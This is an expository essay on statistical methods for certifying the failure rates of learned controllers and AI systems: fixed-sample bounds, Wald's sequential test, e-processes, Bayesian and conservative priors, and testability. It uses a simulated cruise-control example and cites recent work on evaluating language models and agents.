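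They also applied the safety part of the check to 25 controllers from a public collection, for simulated robots that walk, hop or run. Only six passed. The people who trained these controllers had rewarded them for staying in a safe state, but a controller can earn a high average reward and still fall in a few percent of runs.

Curcio and colleagues write that their controller guarantees that a human-shaped robot "never falls regardless of its initial state". Their certificate only limits how often the robot falls, and doesn't show that it never will. A robot that fell from one starting position in 1,000 would still get through 1,000 random runs without falling about 37% of the time.

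Repeated checking raises the chance of error, because the 99% applies to a single check. Suppose training produces 20 controllers in succession, each with a failure rate slightly above 1%, and each gets its own check. The chance that at least one passes can be as high as 18%. Dividing the permitted error among the 20 checks would solve this with a modest increase in testing, from 459 to 757 clean runs per check.

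### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to the distribution from which the company drew its tests. If that distribution never includes hard braking on a wet road, the controller could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail every time a customer brakes hard on one. More tests from the same distribution wouldn't reveal this failure. Applying the limit to real traffic requires a separate argument about how the test distribution relates to the situations customers meet.

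Modest changes in conditions can make a controller fail much more often. GS and colleagues tested a controller that steers a simulated robot to a target, and it failed in 2.9% of runs under normal conditions. When they added random noise to its sensor readings and actions, on a scale of a tenth of their normal range, it failed in 68%. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained controllers for a small drone in stages, certifying each stage over a wider range of starting conditions than the last. In a more detailed simulator, neither of the two first-stage controllers could complete a course of waypoints, though both had passed the check for their own range.

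The calculation also assumes that chance determines everything the controller doesn't. Other drivers make choices, which computer scientists call nondeterministic when a model lists the options without giving their probabilities. Hérault and colleagues restricted their method to systems without such choices, and randomized the order in which the philosophers act. Budde and colleagues allowed such choices and picked among the options with equal probability. The resulting limit is valid for an environment that behaves randomly, but not for one that behaves in the worst possible way.

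A failure limit from random tests can be far too low for a driver who is trying to cause a failure. Suppose the driver ahead decides 20 times during a drive whether to brake, and exactly one sequence of decisions makes the controller violate the distance rule. If the simulator flips a coin for each decision, that sequence comes up about once in a million drives, and a test of 3,000 random drives has a 99.7% chance of missing it. The 0.1% limit is then correct for drivers who brake at random, but a driver who knows the sequence can cause a violation on every drive.

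## Tests that stop as soon as the evidence is enough

The company's limit of 0.1% holds only if, before testing began, it had decided to run 3,000 drives. Testers often prefer to watch the results as they come in. If a controller breaks the distance rule on five of its first 200 drives, there is little reason to run the other 2,800, and if the first 2,500 drives are clean, a manager may ask whether that is enough. In a sequential test, the results so far determine when testing stops. This can greatly reduce the number of runs, but it requires different mathematics, because a company that stops an ordinary test when the result looks good can end up with a false limit much more often than it promised.

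### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s for quality control in factories. The tester names a failure rate that she considers unsafe and a lower one that she considers acceptable. She also sets two tolerated errors:

α = the chance of rejecting a controller at the acceptable rate

β = the chance of accepting a controller at the unsafe rate

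After each drive she updates the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the results so far would be at the unsafe rate, divided by how probable they would be at the acceptable rate. She then follows a fixed rule:

- If the ratio is at most β/(1 − α), she accepts the controller.
- If it is at least (1 − β)/α, she rejects the controller.
- Otherwise she runs another drive.

Suppose the company considers one violation in 1,000 drives unsafe and one in 10,000 acceptable, and tolerates a 5% chance of each error. The thresholds are then 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 and 0.95/0.05 = 19. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean drive multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991, and each violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.0001 = 10. If there are no violations, the ratio reaches 1/19 after

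n = ln 19 / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 3,270 drives

The company's 3,000 clean drives would bring the ratio down to about 1/15, so it would need 270 more.

The test continues after one violation, but the company needs about 2,560 more clean drives to offset it, so it would accept the controller after about 5,830 drives if no others occur. If a second violation occurs within roughly the first 1,850 drives, the ratio passes 19 and the company rejects the controller.

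The thresholds work because every record that leads to acceptance is at least 19 times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the unsafe rate. The total chance of accepting an unsafe controller is therefore at most 1/19 of the chance of accepting an acceptable one, so it can't exceed 5.3%. In this example it is about 5.1%, slightly above 5% because Wald's formulas for the thresholds are approximations. The chance of rejecting a controller at the acceptable rate is just over 2%.

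The fixed plan needs 2,995 clean drives to rule out the same unsafe rate, 275 fewer than Wald's test. But because it allows no violations, it rejects 26% of controllers whose failure rate is one in 10,000. A fixed plan that keeps both errors below 5% would need about 6,300 drives and have to allow up to two violations. Wald's test takes about 4,200 drives on average at the acceptable rate and 2,500 at the unsafe rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at either rate.

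Younes and Simmons's procedure for statistical model checking adapts Wald's test to cases where the verdict on a single run may be wrong. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) used Wald's test to detect whether AI agents had become worse after a change. These agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps and may behave differently each time. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run at $5 to $15 and reports that the test needed 78% fewer runs than a plan with the number of runs fixed in advance. A reduction that large is likely only for agents that are clearly good or clearly bad.

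### Failure rates between the two hypotheses

Wald's error limits do not cover a controller that fails once in 3,000 drives, because that rate falls between the unsafe rate and the acceptable one. Statisticians call this range the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable.

Tests tend to take longest in this region. At a failure rate of about one in 2,560, violations raise the ratio as fast as clean drives lower it. The company would accept about 56% of such controllers. Tests would take an average of 5,300 drives to reach either verdict, and about a quarter would still be running after 6,300. Accepting a controller therefore supports only the claim that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, not the stronger claim that it fails at most once in 10,000 drives.

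The company can shrink the region, but it will need more drives. If it calls one in 2,000 acceptable instead of one in 10,000, the number of clean drives it needs rises from 3,270 to about 5,900.

De Boer, Reijsbergen and Scheinhardt (2015), in *Interactive comparison of hypothesis tests for statistical model checking*, classify tests by what goes wrong when the true rate is close to the threshold. Wald's test can give the wrong answer more often than its stated error rate. Some other tests may end without an answer, and a few always stay within the stated error rate but may need very many runs. None of the model-checking tools they surveyed used a test of this last kind. They suggest that Wald's test may be popular partly because Younes and Simmons used it in their early paper.

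### Stopping when the interval looks good

A company that doesn't know about Wald's test might recalculate its ordinary 95% Clopper–Pearson limit after every drive and stop when the limit falls below 0.1%. Suppose the controller's true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, so any limit below 0.1% is wrong. If there have been no violations, the limit first falls below 0.1% after 2,995 drives, and the chance of that is 5%. If there has been a violation, the company keeps testing and gets another chance to stop at 4,742 drives, then another at 6,294, and so on.

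| Violations so far | Drives at which the limit falls below 0.1% | Chance that the company has stopped by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 9,151 | 11.9% |

*Chance of reporting a false limit when the true failure rate is 0.1% and the company checks after every drive.*

By the fifth opportunity, the chance of a false limit is more than double the nominal 5%, and it keeps growing. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this problem is general. If an analyst keeps recalculating a standard interval, such as Clopper–Pearson, at a high enough confidence level, there are true values that it will eventually exclude with probability one.

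Using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data is called optional stopping, and it has misled researchers in many fields. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a psychology study that claimed benefits from "power posing". The study's lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had checked for an effect after about 25 subjects, then after another 10, another 7 and another 5. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant.

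Evaluations of language models can go wrong in a similar way. *CELEUS* (2026) tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which keeps updating an interval for a model's error rate and stops once the interval is narrow enough. In simulations where the true rate was known, the final interval missed it 16.1% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. Repeated checking may be only part of the cause, since Cer-Eval also uses the results to group the test questions.

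If the company knows in advance how many times it will look, it can divide the permitted 5% among the looks, as in the Bonferroni correction. With ten looks, each gets 0.5%, and the company needs about 5,300 clean drives for a limit of 0.1%. This method requires more drives than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap between looks, each of which includes all the data from the earlier ones.

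### E-processes and Ville's inequality

A more efficient solution comes from thinking of a test as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the controller fails at least once in 1,000 drives. She starts with $1 and puts all her money into a new bet on each drive. For every dollar she puts in, she gets back about $1.0009 after a clean drive and $0.10 after a violation. If the failure rate is exactly one in 1,000, her expected return per dollar is

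0.999 × 1.0009 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the controller fails more often, she loses money on average. She can expect to make money only if the hypothesis is false, which means that a large fortune is evidence against it.

Her money is an example of an e-process, a running score that is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value when one stops is at most 1, however one decides when to stop, as long as the decision depends only on what has been seen so far.

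The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. In modern notation, Ville's inequality is

probability that the score ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α at 5%, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a true hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Her bets are fair or worse, so they can't raise her average fortune above $1. If she had a 6% chance of reaching $20, she could stop as soon as she got there, and her average final fortune would be at least 0.06 × $20 = $1.20.

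The inequality covers every moment of the test at once, so the company can check the score after each drive and stop when it reaches 20, when the money runs out, or for any other reason. Unlike with Wald's test, it doesn't have to choose a stopping rule in advance. If it stops before the score reaches 20, it hasn't shown at this level that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but it can resume later without invalidating the guarantee.

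The gambler's return on each drive is the reciprocal of Wald's likelihood ratio for that drive. Her return is 0.9999/0.999 for a clean drive and 0.0001/0.001 for a violation. After 3,000 clean drives, Wald's ratio is about 1/15 and she has about $15. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove that a running likelihood ratio is always an e-process against the hypothesis in its denominator. If every drive is clean, she reaches $20 after 3,327 drives, 57 more than Wald's test needs.

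She could also bet more aggressively, multiplying her money by 1/0.999 after each clean drive and losing all of it after a violation. That bet is fair too, and it would get her to $20 after 2,995 clean drives, as many as in the fixed plan. But after a single violation, no number of clean drives could win any money back. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

### Confidence sequences

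The company may want a limit on the failure rate that it can check at any time, not just a verdict on one rate. A confidence sequence provides this by giving an interval after each test, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only at a sample size fixed in advance.

To construct an upper limit on the failure rate, the company imagines a separate gambler for each possible rate u, who starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is lower than u. It excludes every rate whose gambler has reached $20. The limit can be wrong only if the gambler betting against the true rate ever reaches $20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of this is at most 5%.

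Each gambler also has to decide how much to risk. If x is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean drive, a bet of size λ multiplies her money by

1 + λ(u − x)

For u = 0.001, the bet that corresponds to Wald's ratio has λ ≈ 0.9. It loses money in the long run if the controller fails more often than about once in 2,560 drives, even though a rate of one in 1,500 would make the hypothesis false. A smaller bet would eventually win at that rate, but more slowly. Since the gambler doesn't know the true rate, she can divide her dollar evenly among bets of every size from λ = 0 to λ = 1 and let each part grow or shrink separately.

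With bets divided in this way, 3,000 clean drives give a limit of about 0.15%, compared with 0.10% for the ordinary calculation. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 4,500 clean drives instead of 2,995. A company that is certain it will look at the results only once has no reason to run the extra drives.

As with the ordinary limit, the drives must be independent and the result covers only the test distribution. If the company repairs the controller during the test, the repaired version is a new controller and needs its own test. Some e-processes, such as those in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), are for audits in which the auditor chooses the test cases.

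### Savings in model checking and language-model evaluation

Kueffner and colleagues used confidence sequences to check Markov decision processes, models in which someone chooses an action in each state and chance determines what happens next. The analyst doesn't know the probabilities and wants to estimate the highest achievable chance of reaching some goal. The usual procedure is to simulate some runs, calculate intervals for the unknown probabilities, and simulate more if the answer isn't precise enough. Most earlier papers used the full permitted error in every round, which invalidated their proofs of correctness.

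One earlier method, from 2019, divided the permitted error correctly in its proof, but its original code had a bug. A corrected version needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method on each problem, while the best of the new methods needed 1.3 times as many. Confidence sequences account for only some of this difference, because the older round-by-round approach needed 5.9 times as many samples as the best method when Kueffner and colleagues gave it Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better schedule.

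For language models, choosing questions well can reduce the number of answers that need checking. *CELEUS* uses a small model to predict which questions a larger one will get wrong, then corrects the predictions by checking selected answers. On three standard sets of questions, it needed 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a plain e-process with random sampling to get an interval no wider than five percentage points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the number fell from 8,144 to 3,242. But when Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared several ways of choosing questions in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, picking them uniformly at random sometimes worked best.

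Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address a question closer to safety. Developers can often fix or plan for failures they have already seen, so they worry most about new kinds. Li and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and this limit is valid at any time. Their gamblers bet that the probability is below some value. Early in testing, almost every failure is new and the gamblers lose heavily, so the method keeps some money in reserve for gamblers who start later.

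They tried it on records of people using AI coding agents, with another AI model sorting the failures into 538 kinds. The probability of a new kind of failure started at about 15%. Showing at 95% confidence that this probability had fallen below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. It may have taken this many partly because the true probability stayed close to 10% for a long time. Li and colleagues prove that any method with this guarantee can face an arbitrarily long wait when the true value is just below the threshold.

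Checking thousands of sessions for failures is expensive, so they also tested a version that relies on a cheap automatic judge and checks only some of its verdicts. It needed 896 checked sessions instead of 3,045, but the agents had to complete 8,943 sessions in total. Whether this saves money depends on how the cost of running an agent compares with the cost of checking its work. Neither version accounts for how much harm a failure would do, so a developer could meet the 10% target while a catastrophic kind of failure remained undetected.

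## The view that the answer depends on what was believed before

Neither a confidence bound nor the result of Wald's test gives the probability that the company's controller is safe, and Bayesian statisticians think the company needs that probability. They use a probability distribution to describe what someone believes about the unknown failure rate, and call it the prior before the tests and the posterior after them. On this view, two people with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same 3,000 clean drives without either making a mistake.

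### Updating a uniform prior

To apply Bayes' theorem after n clean drives, the company multiplies the prior weight of each possible failure rate p by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n clean drives at that rate. After it rescales the weights to add up to 1, high rates have lost almost all their weight.

Suppose the company starts with a uniform prior, which makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Its probability of seeing n clean drives is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all rates:

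∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

Dividing the part of this integral that comes from rates below u by the whole integral gives

probability that the failure rate is below u = 1 − (1 − u)^(n+1)

For u = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the probability that the failure rate is below u is 95.03%, up from 0.1% before the tests. This is almost the same number as the company's earlier confidence bound, but anyone who accepts the uniform prior can read it as a 95% chance that this particular controller's failure rate is below 0.1%.

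The average of the posterior is 1/(n + 2), which gives an estimated failure rate of one in 3,002. Dividing violations by drives would give zero. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) introduced formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions about the failure rate and information about the input distribution. The tester can adjust the estimate if that information changes. For the parts of a self-driving car, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends the estimate from a uniform prior.

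### An even chance of passing as many again

The same integral shows what to expect from further tests. The probability of 2n clean drives in a row is 1/(2n + 1), so after n clean drives

probability that the next n are clean = [1/(2n + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

After n clean drives, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the company, which has 3,000 clean simulated drives, the chance that the next 3,000 are clean is 3,001/6,001, or almost exactly one half. It can therefore be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1% and still think a violation in the next 3,000 drives is about as likely as not. For a day of 20,000 customer drives like the simulated ones, the chance of no violations is only 13%.

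Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for systems that run continuously. With a flat prior on the number of failures per hour, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. Without other knowledge, someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must first watch it run that long without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that tests alone can't justify the failure rates required of the most critical software.

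They also calculated how confident an observer must be before a test for a pass to satisfy the requirement. Suppose the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. In the most favourable example they give, the observer must already have put that chance at 46%. The test raises it to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

### Three priors for the same 3,000 drives

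Littlewood and Strigini admit that their flat prior is unrealistic. To see how much the choice of prior matters, suppose three engineers review the company's result. Ana uses the flat prior. Ben has worked on earlier controllers that broke the distance rule about once in 100 drives, so his prior density is proportional to p(1 − p)^199, which has a mean of about 1% and very little weight near zero. Carla thinks there is a 10% chance that the controller never fails, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all failure rates.

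| Engineer | Chance that the rate is below 0.1%, before the tests | The same chance after 3,000 clean drives | Chance that the next 3,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Ben | 1.8% | 82.9% | 26.6% |
| Carla | 10.1% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Ben ends up less confident than Ana, even though he expected a failure rate of about 1% and she expected 50%. Ana's prior puts most of its weight on very high rates, which a few dozen clean drives rule out. After that, the result depends on how much weight the prior gives to rates of one in 1,000 compared with rates near zero, and Ben considers rates near zero improbable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the uniform prior as generally conservative because its average is one half, but after a long clean record it can give a more optimistic result than an informed prior.

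### The probability that a system never fails

Carla is now 99.7% sure that the controller never fails. Ana still gives this zero probability, because a smooth prior like hers assigns zero probability to any exact failure rate, including zero, and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability from zero. A single violation would have reduced Carla's probability that the controller never fails to zero, but it would have changed Ana's forecast for the next trial very little. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows, in a worked example with a uniform prior, that one failure in n trials lowers the chance of success on the next trial only to n/(n + 2). For Ana, that would mean 99.93% instead of 99.97%.

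*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) uses "probability of perfection" to mean the probability that software will never fail in a specific operating environment. The idea is attractive because it covers a system's whole life. To have a 99% chance of surviving 100 uses without a failure, a system needs a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and for 1,000 uses it needs about one in 100,000, whereas a 99% probability of perfection is enough for any number of uses.

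Carla's confidence rose so sharply because she spread the rest of her belief over failure rates that were mostly easy to rule out. Suppose she had instead put the other 90% on a rate of exactly one in 10,000. A controller with that rate passes 3,000 drives 74% of the time, so the clean result would have raised her probability of perfection only from 10% to 13%. Zhao and colleagues work out the worst case for an assessor who gives perfection a 50% chance and is 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Even an infinite number of clean tests might raise the 50% only to 50.5%, because an imperfect system could have a failure rate so small that it never causes a failure in testing. They get more useful numbers by excluding priors they think no reasonable assessor would hold. With a smooth, single-peaked distribution for the imperfect case, 10,000 clean tests raise the 50% to 78%.

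The initial 50% still needs a justification. For conventional software, an engineer may be able to argue that the task and the design are simple and that parts of the design have formal proofs, so the designers may have got everything right. Nobody can argue this about a controller with millions of trained weights, because three neurons are enough to hide a fault in a thousandth of the input range. The argument is even less plausible for language models, which usually choose each word at random from a distribution. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives each prompt its own failure probability and points out that seeing no failures in a finite number of attempts does not mean this probability is zero.

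A simple device that monitors a learned system is more plausibly perfect than the learned system itself. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and John Rushby for a system with two channels that fails only if both channels fail. If one channel has a known failure rate and the other is possibly perfect, the chance that both fail is at most the first channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. Suppose the learned controller fails once in 1,000 drives, and a simple emergency brake that could prevent every such violation has a 10% chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a given drive is then at most 1 in 10,000. The result requires that the controller's failure on a given drive does not change the probability that the brake is imperfect.

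### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts can describe their beliefs as a complete probability distribution. In the early 1990s, British nuclear experts couldn't agree that the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor had a failure probability below one in 10,000. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that people were fairly confident of the one in 10,000 claim, so they could treat the weaker claim as true.

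In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

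Suppose the company is 90% confident, before testing, that its controller fails at most once in 10,000 drives. It wants to know how confident it can be after 3,000 clean drives that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. To find the worst prior, consider where each part of the belief could go:

- The 90% must go on rates from zero to one in 10,000. A clean result supports these rates least if they are as high as possible, so all 90% goes on exactly one in 10,000.
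- The other 10% could go on rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, but those would satisfy the claim. The worst place for it is just above one in 1,000, where the claim is false but the controller has the best chance of passing anyway.

Bayes' theorem then gives

0.9 × 0.9999^3000 / (0.9 × 0.9999^3000 + 0.1 × 0.999^3000) ≈ 0.667/(0.667 + 0.005) ≈ 99.3%

Every other prior that fits the company's stated belief leads to at least this much confidence. If the company had been 10% confident of meeting the target, the same drives would raise its confidence to 62%. To reach 95%, it would need 830 clean drives if it started at 90%, 3,270 if it started at 50%, and 5,710 if it started at 10%. The figure of 3,270 also appeared in Wald's test, because both calculations use the same likelihood ratio and a 50% prior treats the two hypotheses as equally likely.

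Under this cautious approach, the company can't use its 90% belief to support any claim stronger than one in 10,000, even after a billion clean drives, because that belief doesn't rule out a rate of exactly one in 10,000. To support a stronger claim, it would have to state a further belief about lower rates.

The worst prior also depends on the question. If the company asks how likely the next 3,000 drives are to be clean, the worst prior puts the other 10% at a rate of about one in 2,900, and the answer is 72%. Reusing the prior from the earlier question would give 74%, slightly too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst cases for such predictions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also measures reliability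 as the chance that the next n tasks all succeed, but replaces the single exact prior with imprecise probabilities.

### How many miles a self-driving car needs

The best-known application to learned systems is *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which studies self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. In an earlier study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a confidence bound to calculate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

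Zhao and colleagues supposed that the manufacturer was already 90% confident that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. With the worst prior consistent with that belief, 69 million miles are enough. If the manufacturer was 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

Deaths during testing change the comparison. Suppose the claim is that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and 43 fatal events have occurred. A uniform prior then requires 6.4 billion miles in total, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with the 90% prior.

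The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the 90% confidence, a figure Zhao and colleagues chose as an illustration. They suggest that a manufacturer could justify such confidence with a safety subsystem that has no learned parts, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The manufacturer would still have to show that the subsystem prevents nearly all fatal errors by the learned driver, including errors nobody has seen yet.

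### Doubt about independence

All these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If the tests are independent, λ equals p. If λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of n clean tests is 1 − p for any n.

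Salako and Zhao considered assessors who put 5% on positive correlation between tests and 5% on negative correlation, and again took the worst prior consistent with those beliefs. As clean tests accumulated, the assessors' confidence that the system met its target rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. They prove that in their model confidence eventually falls towards zero whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero. Doubts about negative correlation made no visible difference.

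A simplified version of the running example shows why. Suppose the company gives these probabilities to three possibilities:

- 90%: the failure rate is one in 10,000, and the tests are independent.
- 5%: the rate is just above one in 1,000, and the tests are independent.
- 5%: the rate is just above one in 1,000, and all tests have the same outcome.

Confidence in the good controller rises from 90% to almost 93% after about 2,200 clean drives, then falls to 87% after 10,000 and 47% after 30,000. A controller that fails once in 10,000 drives would very probably have failed within 30,000, so a problem with the tests becomes the better explanation. For example, the program that checks the drives might never report a violation.

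The fall to zero comes from very pessimistic assumptions, and few people would want a company to stop testing to protect its confidence. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. But the result shows that a very long clean record is only as convincing as the test equipment is reliable. The company could reduce this doubt by testing its checker on drives known to break the distance rule.

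### Where a prior for a new learned system could come from

The company's 90% could come from its record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects. With a uniform prior on the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The company could therefore justify its 90% if eight earlier controllers had all met the target of one in 10,000. But confirming at 95% confidence that a single controller meets the target takes about 30,000 clean drives. Unless the company already has the records from years of use, it would need about 240,000 drives on the old controllers to save 2,165 on the new one.

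The earlier controllers would also have to be similar to the new one in the ways that affect safety. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. The problem is probably worse for learned systems, because retraining a network on new data can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still weren't collecting basic evidence about their methods, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

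Evaluators of language models have more past results to draw on, since developers often release new versions and run them on the same tests. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a uniform prior to compare models. It suggests that priors from past runs or from experts could reduce the number of trials, but warns that such priors could introduce hidden bias. A prior from past runs is reasonable for estimating an average score, where a moderate amount of new data will correct a mistaken prior. It is much riskier for rare failures, because a test that finds no failures provides little information to correct the prior.

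### The frequentist objection and the reply

Frequentist statisticians, who interpret probabilities as long-run frequencies, object that a prior lets the company's optimism affect the result. Suppose the company claims 90% prior confidence and requires 830 clean drives, but its controller fails slightly more than once in 1,000 drives. The controller has a 44% chance of passing. The confidence bound requires 2,995 clean drives, which would reduce that chance to 5% whatever anyone believed beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't prevent this error, because it takes the worst prior consistent with the stated belief, and here the error comes from the stated belief itself.

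Bayesians reply that the frequentist guarantee doesn't address the regulator's decision, which is about one controller. Littlewood and Strigini call the classical interpretation of confidence "rather contrived" because it refers to experiments that people could have performed but didn't. A regulator will inevitably use other knowledge, such as the quality of the design, and stating that knowledge as a prior lets other people see and challenge it. Littlewood and Strigini add that the two approaches usually give results within a factor of ten of each other unless the prior is very strong.

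Both sides have a point, but the objection is more serious for a new learned system than for a familiar kind of software, because there is little evidence to support a strong prior and the manufacturer has an interest in claiming one. The manufacturer can avoid choosing a prior by reporting how much prior confidence its result requires. Under the conservative method, 3,000 clean drives are enough to make a reader 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, provided the reader was already at least 56% confident that it was at most one in 10,000. A regulator who was less confident than that can ask for more drives.

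## The view that a failed search counts for as much as its power to find faults

A company that can't justify a strong prior may still be able to measure how often its search finds a fault when one exists. On the fourth view, this rate mainly determines how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. The view covers adaptive searches as well as random tests, because how a search chooses its tests doesn't matter if the rate is known.

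### Why finding nothing is evidence

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, this is wrong. Suppose the company's engineers think there is a 20% chance that the controller has a certain kind of fault, and they are about to search for it. Their present probability has to be an average of the two probabilities they could end up with:

P(fault) = P(fault | violation found) × P(violation found) + P(fault | clean result) × P(clean result)

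The probability that a system is unsafe, as judged before a search, is an average of the probabilities after each possible result, so it lies between them. If it starts at 20% and finding a violation would raise it, finding none must lower it. The website Read the Sequences gives this proof and adds that a missing observation may be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that observation.

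The likelihood ratio measures the difference. Let d be the detection probability, and suppose the search never reports a violation that isn't real. A controller without the fault then always gives a clean result, and a controller with it does so with probability 1 − d, so

likelihood ratio = (1 − d)/1 = 1 − d

If the search finds 80% of such faults, the ratio is 0.2. After a failed search, odds of 20 to 80 become 4 to 80, and the chance of a fault falls from 20% to about 5%. If the search really finds only 40% of them, the odds become 12 to 80 and the chance falls only to 13%.

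A failed search can also provide too little evidence to matter. In the earlier example, only one sequence of the driver's 20 braking decisions causes a violation, and 3,000 random drives have a 0.3% chance of including it. If the estimated probability of such a fault was 20% before the search, finding no violation lowers it to 19.95%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed missing fossils in this way. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once existed, but few animals become fossils and people find few of those. Failing to find an intermediate form is therefore almost as probable with a common ancestor as without one, and counts only slightly against common ancestry. The popular saying is a reasonable warning about cases like this. It also applies to HAWK, because nobody knew how often expert reviewers find a weakness when such a scheme has one.

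### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo reaches a related conclusion without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. On her account, a claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. Popper also wanted severe tests, but Mayo thinks passing one gives positive grounds for accepting a claim. In one of her examples, a traveller checks several scales with books of known weight before she trusts their readings of her own weight.

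Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. After 3,000 clean random drives, the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 has passed with a severity of 95%, because a controller with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once in those drives. The claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 has passed with a severity of only 26%. The claim that the controller never fails has barely been tested, since the drives would nearly always miss a sufficiently rare fault.

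A claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and a test that exposes 95% of the faulty ones. All 200 perfect programs pass, along with about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so only 29% of the programs that pass are perfect.

Mayo has answered similar examples by arguing that the share of good items in a population doesn't show how well anyone has tested a particular one. That is true, but a buyer who picks a program from those that passed will get a faulty one 71% of the time.

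### Testability

Bertolino and Strigini define a program's testability as the probability that a single test, on an input drawn from a stated distribution, exposes a problem if the program is faulty. This depends partly on the oracle, which is the person or program that decides whether a run was correct. For the cruise controller, the oracle is the program that compares the gap with the safe distance. If it misses one violation in five, testability is a fifth lower than with a perfect oracle.

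Let P be the prior probability that the program has no faults, t its testability, and T the number of independent clean tests. Bayes' theorem gives

probability of no faults after T clean tests = P / [P + (1 − P)(1 − t)^T]

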